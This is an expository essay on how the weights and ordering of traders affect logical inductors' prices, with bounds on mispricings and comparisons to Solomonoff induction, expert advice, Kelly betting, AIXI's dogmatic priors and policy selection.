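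If the builder instead adds a trader that buys 0.1 − p shares, the limit is 0.1. Any other limit between 0 and 1 is also possible with a large enough budget, so no single C works for all logical inductors. Suppose φ is undecidable and has a complexity of 30 bits. If the builder sets its limit to 2^(−50), the inductor's C is at most 2^(−20), or about one in a million, and a lower limit would reduce that bound further.

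The method also works for several sentences at once. Consider an infinite string of bits about which there are no axioms. A logical inductor for sentences about such a string is called a universal inductor, and its limiting prices form a probability distribution over infinite strings. Suppose the builder wants to choose the limiting probabilities of the 1,024 possible values of the first ten bits. The builder gives each value a positive target, with the targets summing to 1, and adds a trader that demands "target minus price" shares of each. The trader's average gain, weighted by the targets, is the sum of the squared distances between prices and targets. By the same argument, every price converges to its target.

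For any probability distribution over infinite strings, there are therefore universal inductors whose limits come as close to it as you like on any finite set of events that each depend on finitely many bits. That is, the limits are dense under weak convergence. Non-dogmatism keeps them from reaching certainty, so a builder who wants the first ten bits to be 1s can set the probability of that to 0.999999 but not to 1. The result also holds for inductors with axioms, as long as the target distributions agree with what the axioms prove.

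Under strong convergence, which also compares events that depend on infinitely many bits, the limits of universal inductors are not dense. Let W be an infinite string for which no program can find all its bits, even if it can revise its guess about each bit any finite number of times. The limit of every universal inductor gives W probability 0, so these limits cannot converge strongly to the distribution that gives W probability 1.

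To see why, suppose some limit gave W a positive probability. Then for some beginning of W, perhaps its first 500 bits, W alone would have more than half the total probability of all strings with that beginning. A program could guess each later bit of W by checking which value currently has the higher price among those strings. Since prices converge, the program would revise each guess only finitely many times and end up right, which no program can do for W.

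For any finite set of undecidable questions, logical inductors can converge to almost any probabilities that the axioms and the laws of probability allow. Only infinitely detailed claims, such as "the string is exactly W", restrict these probabilities further.

### No computable date

For every theorem, there is a day after which the price stays within a cent of $1. No program can take any sentence and return a day that is correct whenever the sentence is a theorem, so a builder has no general way to calculate in advance how long to run the market. Garrabrant and colleagues show that such a program would let us decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible. Their proof, outlined earlier, relies on non-dogmatism, which guarantees that the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1.

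Deciding provability would in turn solve the halting problem. Let φ be the sentence "program M eventually stops". If M stops, Peano arithmetic can prove φ by tracing each step of the run. If M never stops, φ is false and Peano arithmetic doesn't prove it. We could therefore find out whether M stops by deciding whether φ is provable, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every M.

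The argument doesn't apply to a program that waits for a proof of φ before it returns a day, since that program would run forever on unprovable sentences. Such a program wouldn't help the builder much, because nobody needs the price of φ once there is a proof.

The theorem is about the prices of a single inductor. We might also ask when two inductors start to agree, which can happen before either price is near $1. A similar proof shows that no program can answer this question for every choice the builder might make, though some cases are easy. For example, if the builder swaps two entries that never trade, both inductors have the same prices from day 1.

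For any sentence φ, we can build one market with the added trader that aims for 0.9 and another with the one that aims for 0.1. Suppose a program could take any φ and return a day after which, if φ is a theorem, the two markets' prices for φ stay within 10 cents of each other. We could then search in parallel for a proof of φ, a refutation of φ, and a later day on which the prices differ by more than 10 cents. If φ is a theorem, we would find a proof and never find such a day. If φ is refutable, we would find a refutation. If φ is undecidable, the prices converge to 0.9 and 0.1, so we would find such a day. We could again decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible, so there is no such program.

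For each theorem, there is still some day after which the choice between these two markets hardly matters. But the builder has no general way to calculate that day in advance.

### Every inductor as a market

LIA is only one way to produce a logical inductor, and another algorithm might not use traders at all. But we can still describe any logical inductor's prices as those of a market that contains every efficient trader and one additional trader.

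Adding one balancing trader to the list can make the market clear at the prices of any logical inductor. Each day, this trader places the exact opposite of the total order that the listed traders, with their budgets and weights, would place at those prices. The orders cancel, so the market clears. It might also clear at other prices, but the balancing trader can prevent this by adding an order that is zero at the chosen prices and pushes back strongly at any others.

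If the balancing trader had unlimited money, this would work for any prices. With a limited budget, it works only if the listed traders' combined gains are limited, because the balancing trader loses whatever they gain. The trader in the earlier example gains $22.50 from a market that underprices the pair "φ" and "not φ" by 15 cents for 1,000 days. If it is first on the list, its copies have a total weight of 1/2, so the balancing trader loses $11.25 to it.

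With finitely many traders, the criterion guarantees that the combined gains are bounded, because each trader's gains are. With infinitely many, whether the combined gains are bounded can depend on the weights. Suppose trader k gains 4^k dollars in total. With weights of 2^(−k), the weighted gains are $2, $4, $8 and so on, and their sum grows without bound. With weights of 8^(−k), they are 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, which add up to $1. Small enough weights exist for every logical inductor, but they depend on the inductor and may not be computable. The standard weights of 2^(−k−b) may not be small enough for every inductor.

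The order and weights of the listed traders therefore don't determine the prices if the builder can also add a trader of any kind. The markets built to reach 0.9 and 0.1 have the same list and weights, and differ only in the trader the builder added. A balancing trader may be ineligible for the list, because it has to compute the inductor's prices, which can take far longer than polynomial time.

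LIA has no balancing trader, so its prices are much more restricted. With the pair-buying trader first on its list, LIA could never underprice the pair by 15 cents for 1,000 days. If it did, TradingFirm would gain $11.25 from that trader and lose at most $2 on the others, so it would be at least $9.25 ahead. But MarketMaker's prices keep TradingFirm from ever getting more than $1 ahead.

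## How long a trader's starting weight keeps its effect

MarketMaker's $1 limit on TradingFirm also limits how much each trader on the list can gain. We can use that limit to work out how many errors LIA can make before a trader far down the list forces it to stop.

### A ceiling on each trader's gains

The derivation that follows is new here and does not appear in *Logical Induction*, though it only combines two lemmas that Garrabrant and colleagues prove there. Take the copy of trader k with budget b, and let G be its gain so far in some plausible world. TradingFirm receives 2^(−k−b) × G from this copy, and its other copies can together be at most $2 down. The firm is therefore at least 2^(−k−b) × G − 2 dollars ahead. But MarketMaker never lets the firm get more than $1 ahead in any plausible world, so

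G ≤ 3 × 2^(k+b).

For trader 20 with a budget of $1, the ceiling is 3 × 2^21 dollars, or about $6.3 million. If the trader earns ten cents each time LIA misprices a certain kind of sentence, LIA can misprice such sentences about 63 million times before the trader reaches the ceiling. Trader 30's ceiling is 1,024 times as high, which allows about 64 billion mispricings.

These figures are a little too pessimistic. If a trader's net loss never reaches $1, its copies with larger budgets make the same trades as its $1 copy. All the copies together have twice the weight of the $1 copy alone, which halves the 63 million to 31 million.

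LIA can come close to the lower figure in a small market. Suppose a new true sentence appears every day, and the deductive process proves it by the next day. Trader 1 demands 0.9 − p shares of the day's sentence, trader 20 always buys one share, and nobody else trades. Trader 20's copies have a total weight of about one millionth, so trader 1 can cancel their order by selling about two millionths of a share, which it does at a price barely above 90 cents. Trader 1 therefore takes more than 5 million days to lose its first dollar. Budgeter then stops trader 1's $1 copy, which halves trader 1's weight, so it loses the next dollar in half the time. In total, trader 1 holds the price near 90 cents for about 10 million days.

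### What reinvestment changes

Trader 20 in this market buys one share a day no matter how much it has earned. Suppose another trader starts with $1 and buys half a share for every dollar it currently has. At a price of 90 cents, it spends 45 cents of each dollar and makes a profit of 5 cents, so its wealth grows by 5% with each mispriced sentence. It never risks all its money, so Budgeter never stops its $1 copy.

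After n mispricings this trader has 1.05^n dollars. At place 20 it would exceed the ceiling on the 321st, so LIA can misprice at most 320 sentences in this way. Each place further down the list doubles the ceiling, so the trader needs about 14 more mispricings to reach it. The number of extra mispricings that a low position allows is now proportional to the logarithm of one over the weight, rather than to one over the weight.

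The table gives the largest number of mispricings for a copy with a budget of $1. The last two columns use a weight with the factor 1/(k(k + 1)) instead of 2^(−k).

| Place on the list | Ten cents each time, 2^(−k) | 5% growth, 2^(−k) | Ten cents each time, 1/(k(k + 1)) | 5% growth, 1/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 52 | 120 | 52 |
| 10 | 61,440 | 178 | 6,600 | 133 |
| 20 | 63 million | 320 | 25,200 | 160 |
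| 30 | 64 billion | 462 | 55,800 | 176 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10^31 | 1,457 | 606,000 | 225 |

If we add the reinvesting trader to the small market at place 30, the price reaches 91 cents after about 330 of its trades. Without this trader, the price stays below 91 cents for about 10 million days.

The reinvesting trader is a separate program, so it may come much later on the list than the simple one. It could be more than 4 million places down and still correct the price after fewer mispricings than a trader at place 20 that earns ten cents each time. But at that place it would make no trades for the first 4 million days.

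### Wealth in the place of belief

The same logarithm appears in other work on markets and forecasting. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market in which every trader follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of wealth. If a trader gives an event probability p and the price m is lower, they stake a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on it. For example, a trader who thinks an event is 70% likely and can buy at 50 cents stakes 40% of their wealth.

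The price m that balances supply and demand in this market is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If the event happens, the wealth of a trader who gave it probability p is multiplied by p/m, and otherwise by (1 − p)/(1 − m). Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by the same factors, so wealth here behaves exactly like a prior probability.

Suppose one Kelly bettor gives every sentence a probability of 0.9, another gives every sentence 0.1, and one of them has twice the wealth of the other. As in the market with traders A and B, the price is 0.633 if the first is richer and 0.367 if the second is. If several sentences in a row then turn out to be true, the gap between these two possible prices falls from 27 percentage points to 10 after one sentence, 1.4 after two and 0.2 after three.

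Beygelzimer and colleagues measure errors by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100% and about 0.1 if it was 90%. They show that the market's total loss exceeds any one trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the trader's starting share of all wealth. The proof resembles the derivation of the ceiling above, with the market's fixed total wealth in place of MarketMaker's $1 limit. A trader's final share of that wealth is w times e raised to the power of the market's total loss minus the trader's, and this share can't exceed 1.

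If a bettor starts with a share of 2^(−21), the weight of trader 20's $1 copy, the market's total loss can therefore exceed the bettor's by at most 14.6. If the bettor is always certain and right, the market can price true sentences at 90 cents at most 138 times.

The same limit applies to forecasters who use no money. In prediction with expert advice, a forecaster averages the predictions of several experts and reduces each expert's weight as that expert makes errors. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, give the standard result that the forecaster's total loss exceeds any expert's by at most

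(1/η) × ln(1/starting weight),

whatever the experts predict and whatever happens. The constant η depends on how the forecaster measures loss. It is 1 for log loss and 1/2 for the squared error of a probability. With squared error, a forecaster who gives a perfect expert a starting weight of 2^(−21) can be off by ten percentage points at most 2,911 times.

The result requires a loss function with suitable curvature, such as log loss or squared error. For losses that are only bounded, *Non-exponentially weighted aggregation* (2020) gives a limit that includes both the logarithm and a second term that grows with the number of rounds. With the usual choice of η, the total can grow as the square root of the number of rounds.

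These limits do not automatically apply to LIA, because it never raises a trader's weight for its gains. A trader gains influence only by placing larger orders. The logarithmic limit therefore applies to a good forecasting method only if the list contains a trader that bets on its forecasts and reinvests, and the limit depends on that trader's place in the list. Suppose 70% of sentences of some kind are true, LIA prices them all at 50 cents, and the process settles each one before the next comes up. A Kelly bettor at place 20 multiplies its wealth by 1.4 for each true sentence and by 0.6 for each false one. Its wealth doubles about every eight sentences and reaches the ceiling after about 190.

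If traders reinvest more cautiously, the starting weights keep their effect for longer. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with equal starting wealth who each staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount. After 150 rounds, wealth was spread much more evenly than it would have been under Bayes' theorem, and the price still swung widely around the frequency of the event.

### Mispricings and days

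The ceiling is an amount in dollars, so a trader that can safely place larger orders reaches it sooner. For the earlier pair "φ" and "not φ", let d be $1 minus the sum of the two prices. On day n, a trader can buy 2^n × d pairs, or sell 2^n × |d| pairs if d is negative. The number 2^n has only n + 1 binary digits, so the trader can write it down in polynomial time. The trader gains 2^n × d² dollars from that day's order and never loses anything, so its budgets never restrict it.

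If this trader is at place 20, its copies have a total weight of 2^(−20), so 2^(n−20) × d² can be at most 3. The two prices must therefore add up to $1 to within about 5 cents on day 30 and within a fifth of a cent on day 40. Here each place further down the list delays both dates by one day, and we can calculate them in advance. A trader can correct a theorem's price in the same way once the process has released the theorem.

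The starting weights can affect sentences that the process has not yet settled for much longer. A trader that buys such a sentence loses money in some plausible world, so its budget limits its orders. With $1, it can hold fewer than two shares at 50 cents each, even if it knows of a thousand true sentences at that price. It gets its money back only when the process settles a sentence or it can sell its shares for more than it paid.

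Garrabrant and colleagues design a trader for several of their proofs that tracks which of its trades are still open and never has more than one share in open trades altogether. A trade stops counting as open only when a search has confirmed that it will show a profit in every plausible world. The trader doesn't raise its limit as it gets richer, because the proofs only require its gains to grow without bound, which they do anyway if the opportunities keep coming.

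A trader that reinvests also has to wait for its money. Suppose it makes one trade at a time. If the process takes 1,000 days to settle each sentence, the 320 mispricings at place 20 take 320,000 days. If the process settles the nth sentence on day 2^n, they take 2^320 days, a number with 97 digits. No program can calculate in general when a theorem will be released, so we usually cannot convert a number of mispricings into a date.

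A trader may also have few chances to trade. One that bets only on sentences that come up on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on may be right every time and still have made just six trades by day 1,000,000. In work on expert advice, Mourtada and Maillard describe experts who predict only in some rounds, and the guaranteed limit on the forecaster's extra loss likewise covers only those rounds.

Finally, trader k has no effect at all before day k. Expert advice has a version of this problem as well, since new experts may arrive while the forecasting is under way. Mourtada and Maillard give each newcomer the weight it would have if it had made the forecaster's own predictions up to then. The forecaster's extra loss, counted from the newcomer's arrival, is at most

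(1/η) × ln(sum of all starting weights so far / the newcomer's starting weight).

The starting weights don't have to add up to 1 in this method, so all experts can have the same weight. With log loss and a million experts, the limit is then 13.8 for every expert, including the last to arrive. With starting weights of 2^(−k), the limit for the millionth expert would be about 693,000. LIA can't give every trader the same weight, but it can use 1/(k(k + 1)). For the reinvesting trader at place 1,000,000, this reduces the maximum number of mispricings from about 14 million to 603, all of them after day 1,000,000.

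### Why no single trader can replace the list

In ordinary trading, where a trader profits only from changes in price, a builder can't avoid the problem by finding one trader that does well in every market and putting it first. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) shows that for every trading program that always returns an exact position, there is a computable series of prices on which the program never makes a profit.

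The proof runs the trader's program to compute its next move. The next price is lower if the trader holds shares and higher if it has sold shares it doesn't own. Suppose a trader buys one share at $100, then switches to being one share short, then stops trading. With steps of 10%, the prices are $100, $90, $99 and $108.90, and the trader loses $10 and then $9.

MarketMaker also uses the traders' rules against them, but it only has to keep their combined gain small. Shares in a logical inductor also pay out when the process proves a sentence, and Svozil's markets have no such payout. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to logical inductors, and Svozil doesn't discuss them.

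Svozil also proves a converse, that for every computable series of prices that changes at each step, some trader profits at each step, because it can calculate the next price before it trades. LIA's prices are computable too, but a trader that calculates them may be too slow to be on LIA's list, as the balancing trader may be.

Svozil distinguishes a guaranteed profit from a good result relative to a benchmark. The logarithmic limits for expert advice guarantee only the second. If all the experts with large starting weights are poor, a forecaster can predict about as well as the best of them for a long time and still be badly wrong.

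## Whether one weighting of traders is less arbitrary than another

A builder who wants good traders to have large weights has to rank the programs before seeing how any of them perform. One natural rule is to favour simple programs. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend a preference for simple explanations as common sense. If a watch shows one o'clock, it may really be one o'clock, or it may be three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow, or a friend may have set the watch forward by three hours as a joke. All of these explanations fit the position of the hands, but a person who believed them equally could not use the watch to tell the time.

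### Weighting programs by length

The builder can measure a program's simplicity by its length in bits. She can write the traders in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another, and give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ) instead of LIA's 2^(−k). This weight is the chance that ℓ fair coin tosses spell out the program. No series of tosses can begin with two different programs, so the weights add up to at most 1. The proof that LIA works still applies, as long as only finitely many programs start trading by any given day.

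Listing the programs from shortest to longest isn't enough if LIA's weights stay the same. Suppose a trader's program has 20 bits and 50,000 programs are shorter. The trader is then at best 50,001st on the list, so its weight is at most 2^(−50,001), whereas a weight based on length would be 2^(−20). If this trader starts with $1 and its wealth grows by 5% with each mispriced sentence, the ceiling on its gains allows about 710,000 mispricings with LIA's weights and 320 with weights based on length.

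No method can find the shortest program for every trader, but the builder doesn't need such a method. Every program for a given trader is in the market with its own weight, so the trader's total weight is at least that of its shortest program.

But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose, as before, that trader A aims for a price of 0.9 and trader B for 0.1, and that only the shortest program for each trader counts. In one language A's program might have 30 bits and B's 31, which has the same effect on the balance price as putting A first on LIA's list. In another language the lengths might be reversed, which has the same effect as putting B first. If A's program were ten bits shorter than B's, the price would be 0.899. The builder no longer chooses the order of the traders directly, but she can still get either order by choosing a suitable language.

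### Solomonoff induction and the choice of machine

The same problem arises in Solomonoff induction, a general method for predicting the next bit of a string, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It uses a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine when given the right program. The prior probability M(x) of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x when coin tosses determine the bits of its program. An ℓ-bit program that produces such output adds 2^(−ℓ) to this chance, so strings with short programs get high probabilities. After seeing x, the method assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1.

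The length of the shortest program that prints x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), a close relative of the prefix complexity in the Occam bound. By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| < c.

A compiler lets machine U run programs written for machine V. Anyone with a short program for x on V can put the compiler in front of it and run both on U. The compiler's length doesn't depend on x, so the probabilities that the two machines give to x differ by at most a constant factor. Schmidhuber, in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, equates this factor with the probability of guessing a compiler.

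The constant c has no general upper limit. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Andrey Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable choices would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Suppose c is 200 bits and the data are 100 zeros. On an ordinary machine, a program can print any 100-bit string by quoting it, which takes little more than 100 bits. A difference of 200 bits is therefore larger than the complexity of every string of that length.

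Such a difference can also determine the next prediction. Suppose the two hypotheses are "always 0" and "0 for the first 100 bits, then always 1". On V, the program for the second might be 100 bits shorter, which would make the second hypothesis about 10^30 times as probable as the first. Observing 100 zeros doesn't change these odds, because both hypotheses predict them. If no other hypothesis has much weight, a forecaster using V will then be almost certain that the next bit is a 1.

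The theorem does limit the damage in the long run. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a Solomonoff forecaster makes at most about K(x) errors on a computable string x. A change of machine may add 200 to this limit. That hardly matters over a million bits, but a forecaster with only 100 bits to predict would stay within the limit even if it got every one wrong.

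LIA with length-based weights has a similar invariance. If a compiler from one language to another is 200 bits long, switching languages makes a trader's program at most 200 bits longer, plus a few more if it runs more slowly and needs a higher time limit. Ignoring those few, the trader's weight falls by a factor of at most 2^200. A fall that large raises the ceiling on mispricings by about 2,840 for a trader whose wealth grows by 5% with each one, and multiplies it by about 10^60 for a trader that always earns ten cents from each.

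Several people have looked for a machine that is natural in some technical sense. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, studied universal machines that emulate one another at random. He hoped that they would settle into a stable distribution in which contrived machines were rare, since a contrived machine should be hard to emulate. He proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all machines, and he argues that the reason suggests other attempts must fail too. Restricting the set can remove some of the dependence on the choice of machine. One could also accept only machines with a short compiler on some reference machine, but Leike and Hutter observe that someone must then choose the reference machine.

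### The reply that different priors converge

Defenders of Solomonoff induction often reply that the choice of machine stops mattering once there are enough data. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the old problem of choosing prior probabilities solved, because the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field usually prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine and treat the choice among machines as largely insignificant.

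The argument for convergence starts with two priors that are always within a constant factor of each other, and so give probability zero to the same events. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two such forecasters see the same data, their predictions about all future data will almost surely converge, meaning that they converge except on a set of strings to which both forecasters give probability zero.

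The survey *Solomonoff induction* (2026) is more cautious about invariance, which it says falls far short of guaranteeing that two machines make the same predictions. Invariance guarantees at most that, for two fixed machines, the t-th roots of the probabilities they give to the first t bits converge to each other. The t-th root is a kind of average probability per bit. If the two probabilities differ by a factor of 2^200, their averages differ by a factor of 4 after 100 bits and by 1.4% after 10,000 bits. But two machines with nearly equal averages can still disagree sharply about a particular bit.

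A separate problem is that no program can compute Solomonoff's prior. The standard reply is to approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that a defender who gives this reply cannot also answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying that different priors converge, because the approximations need not converge with each other.

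Neth's argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that builds an infinite string of bits from any computable forecaster. Each bit is the value the forecaster considers less likely based on the earlier bits, or 0 if there is a tie. The forecaster therefore gives each next bit a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n) and the whole string probability zero. The string is computable because the forecaster is.

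Every computable forecaster therefore assigns probability zero to some computable string. Two approximations to Solomonoff's prior may disagree about which strings have probability zero, and then the theorem about convergence doesn't apply to them. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed in 2018 that one of the two must then give some positive probability to their ending up in maximal disagreement, even though they see the same data. A defender could allow only approximations that rule out the same strings, but this would exclude some computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to detect all of them.

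A defender might also say that Solomonoff's prior represents her real beliefs and the approximation is just a tool for calculating them. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that a person or a machine can have beliefs that no computation could represent.

### Whether the dilemma affects logical inductors

A logical inductor's prices are computable, so they don't need to be approximated. Any two inductors over the same axioms agree in the limit on every sentence that the axioms prove or disprove. Logical inductors therefore have both properties for such sentences, while Neth argues that a Solomonoff forecaster cannot have both.

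Putnam's construction has a counterpart in the market. For each n, take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Its price that day is either on the wrong side of 50 cents or exactly at it. But the deductive process eventually computes that price and settles the sentence, so the market can correct its price on later days. Putnam's forecaster predicts each bit only once, and every poor forecast permanently lowers the probability it gives to the string.

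The limiting prices avoid the construction for a different reason. Garrabrant (2016) notes in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* that they need not be computable, although the prices on each day are. They can therefore give a positive probability to every computable string. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices dominate Solomonoff's prior, meaning that the price of any beginning of a string is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it.

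But nobody can act on the limiting prices, because reaching them takes infinitely many days. The prices on any particular day are related to the limit roughly as a computable approximation is to Solomonoff's prior. Two builders who stop their markets on day 1,000 can have very different prices, and it doesn't help them that the markets would have agreed later. The two markets may never agree on undecidable sentences. Logical inductors therefore escape the dilemma only for sentences that the axioms settle, and only for someone who can keep revising their beliefs.

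### A universal prior that stops an agent from learning

So far, the forecaster's beliefs have not affected the data it receives. An agent's beliefs affect its actions, which in turn affect what it observes. Leike and Hutter show that a badly chosen universal prior can do permanent harm in this setting.

They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior over computable environments, which are programs that take its actions and return observations and rewards. It chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Later rewards count less than earlier ones, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

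Leike and Hutter begin with any ordinary universal prior, ξ, and any computable policy, π. The policy might be "always pull the left lever". They then define a new environment, ν, which behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. They combine the two into a new prior:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

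where ε is a small positive number. The new prior is still universal, because every environment that had a positive weight in ξ has one in ξ′.

Suppose ε is 0.01. The agent starts out about 99% sure that it is in ν. While it pulls the left lever, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so nothing it sees changes this probability. It expects the right lever to pay 0 with 99% probability and at most 1 otherwise, so it values that lever at less than 0.01. If it expects 0.02 from the left lever, it keeps pulling the left lever forever, even if the right one would pay 1 every time. One pull of the right lever would show that there is no hell, but the agent never tries it because its prior makes hell so likely.

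The agent gives up the policy only if the reward it expects from following the policy falls to ε or below. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because it can hold an agent to almost any policy. For instance, if the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adapts the proof to other collections of environments.

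A small compiler doesn't prevent this. With ε at 0.01, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs at most 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs, which would barely worsen a pure forecaster's predictions. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the original machine needs a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is simple.

AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have brought, and the invariance theorem for prediction has no counterpart for those actions. Leike and Hutter suggest adding deliberate exploration. One such agent, BayesExp, approaches the best possible reward on average whichever machine its builder picks, but it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent that cares only about its next reward has an easier problem, and it succeeds at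 predicting bits because no threat about the later future can influence it.

A logical inductor that only sets prices does not have this problem. The deductive process releases the same theorems whatever the prices are, so giving a trader a large weight can't block the evidence against it. An agent that uses the prices to choose actions could have the problem if some traders bet on what would happen after actions it never takes, because the process might never settle those bets.

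### Whether trader weights form a prior

The comparison with Solomonoff induction treats a trader's weight as if it were the probability of a hypothesis. Weights and probabilities behave alike in the market with traders A and B, but many traders do not make forecasts. The trader that buys φ and "not φ" together whenever their prices total less than $1 does not predict whether φ is true, so its weight cannot be the probability that it is right about φ.

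In the LessWrong post *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (2018), a user called cousin_it proposed applying Solomonoff's prior directly to mathematics. He would number all sentences, then condition the prior on bit N being 1 when a search finds a proof of sentence N, or 0 when it finds a refutation. He expected the prior to capture every computable regularity among the bits. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in agent foundations, asked which theorem supported this, and he retracted the claim as unproved.

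cousin_it then found an example in which a simpler prior fails. It gives equal weight to two hypotheses. X holds that all even-numbered bits are 0 and the odd-numbered ones are random, and Y holds the reverse. Suppose every bit is in fact 0. X gains on Y at each even bit and loses just as much at each odd one, so the probability of X alternates between 1/2 and 1/3 forever. Just before each even bit it is 1/3, and the forecaster gives that bit a probability of

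1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

of being 0. It never becomes more confident than this, although half of its prior weight was on a hypothesis that gets every even bit right.

In a logical inductor, one trader could buy shares in "this bit is 0" for even bits only. At a price of two thirds of a dollar, it would gain 33 cents each time, so the market must eventually raise the price towards $1. Another trader could do the same for odd bits. Together they move all the prices towards $1, though neither trader describes the whole string. A Bayesian forecaster would need a single hypothesis that predicts both the even and the odd bits. Solomonoff's prior contains one for this string, because "all bits are 0" is a short program.

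Garrabrant gave a harder case in the same discussion. Suppose the even bits are all 1 and no program can predict the odd bits, but the forecaster's prior includes a hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly. This hypothesis gains probability with each odd bit, and can then give the next even bit a 90% chance of being 0. When that bit turns out to be 1, the hypothesis loses a factor of ten relative to a rival that gave 1 a probability of 100%. But if the rival gives each odd bit a 50% chance of being 1, four more odd bits make up the loss, and the hypothesis can mislead the forecaster again. In a logical inductor, a trader that bets only on even bits would profit from each of these errors. Garrabrant says the complaint applies to Bayesian reasoning only where the prior gives the real world probability zero. He thinks mathematics is such a case, because no hypothesis in LIA predicts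 all of it correctly.

In a comment on cousin_it's post, Kosoy wrote that a logical inductor depends on a collection of traders and a "prior" over them. She put the word in quotation marks because several traders may each contribute to the forecasts for a single environment. She also noted that the choice among fixed points is ambiguous, since more than one set of prices can work for the same traders. A Bayesian prior and the data determine a single set of probabilities, but a list of weighted traders doesn't, because the order of the search for prices also matters.

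The average of two universal priors is also a universal prior, but the average of two logical inductors may fail the logical induction criterion (*The set of logical inductors is not convex*). For example, suppose each sentence in a sequence is true exactly when the first inductor's price for it, on a given day, is below 50 cents. The first inductor can do no better than a price of about 50 cents. Suppose the second inductor has time to compute the first one's price, so it prices true sentences near $1 and false ones near $0. The average is then about 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones. A trader that buys the true sentences and sells the false ones at these prices gains about 25 cents on each share.

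A builder who weights traders by length is therefore not stating how probable she thinks each one is. The argument for favoring simple hypotheses, as in the example of the watch, doesn't automatically apply to simple traders. A short program can be a very bad trader, and a good policy for trading one kind of sentence may require a long program.

### Whether an arbitrary starting point is acceptable

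Arguably, some starting point is unavoidable and the choice does no lasting harm. Every learner begins with a tendency to expect some things more than others. Putnam's construction shows that a more ingenious design could not avoid this, since any computable forecaster must rule out some computable strings. Leonard Savage, who defended a personal view of probability, accepted that honest people who communicate freely may still disagree.

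Logical induction also contains other conventions that few people worry about. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the choice of polynomial time for the traders "rather arbitrary". The post proves that an ordinary logical inductor's prices, read only on certain widely spaced days, also satisfy the criterion for exponential-time traders. Changing this convention therefore changes how long someone reading the prices has to wait. Changing the weights has much the same effect for sentences that the axioms prove or disprove.

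The objection is that a mathematical reasoner's beliefs shouldn't depend on a coding convention. People with different priors about the physical world may have had different experiences. For example, Rathmanner and Hutter imagine Fred and Scott walking past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. Scott knows that the next house is number 5, so he takes the idea that the street uses prime numbers more seriously than Fred does. Two logical inductors with the same axioms and deductive process have no such difference in evidence. If one prices "this digit of π is odd" at 0.5 on day 1,000 and the other at 0.2, the reason may be that some trader has a shorter program in one inductor's programming language. That difference in length has nothing to do with π, yet it determines whether an agent pays the $100 in the predictor's deal.

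The defence works for an agent that can wait for the market to correct itself, but it doesn't justify a price that an agent must use before then. An agent that can't wait could follow the practice in work on Solomonoff induction and rely only on conclusions that hold for every language. In the market with traders A and B, however, a suitable language can put the balance price at, or arbitrarily close to, any value between 0.1 and 0.9, so the agent could conclude only that the price lies in that range. In the predictor's deal, the agent should pay if the probability is above 0.25, so it still wouldn't know whether to pay.

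## What a policy frozen early takes from the list of traders

An agent that must act before the market has corrected itself can still make some use of later prices. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes that the agent use the early prices only to choose a policy, which determines how it will act given the later prices. The policy is frozen because the agent doesn't revise it afterwards. If two builders list the same traders in different orders, their agents may permanently follow different policies or may behave identically, depending on the decision they face.

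### Choosing a policy on an early day

Suppose an agent faces a sequence of decision problems and can run the market up to day n before it acts in problem n. It could take the action that looks best at day n's prices. Demski's agent instead stops the market on an earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy. For example, f(n) might be the square root or the logarithm of n.

A policy here is a program that takes the prices of day n as input and returns an action. The agent has a finite set of policies. It uses the prices of day f(n) to calculate its expected gain from each policy, and picks the policy with the highest expected gain. It then continues running the market to day n, gives that day's prices to the chosen policy, and takes the action it returns.

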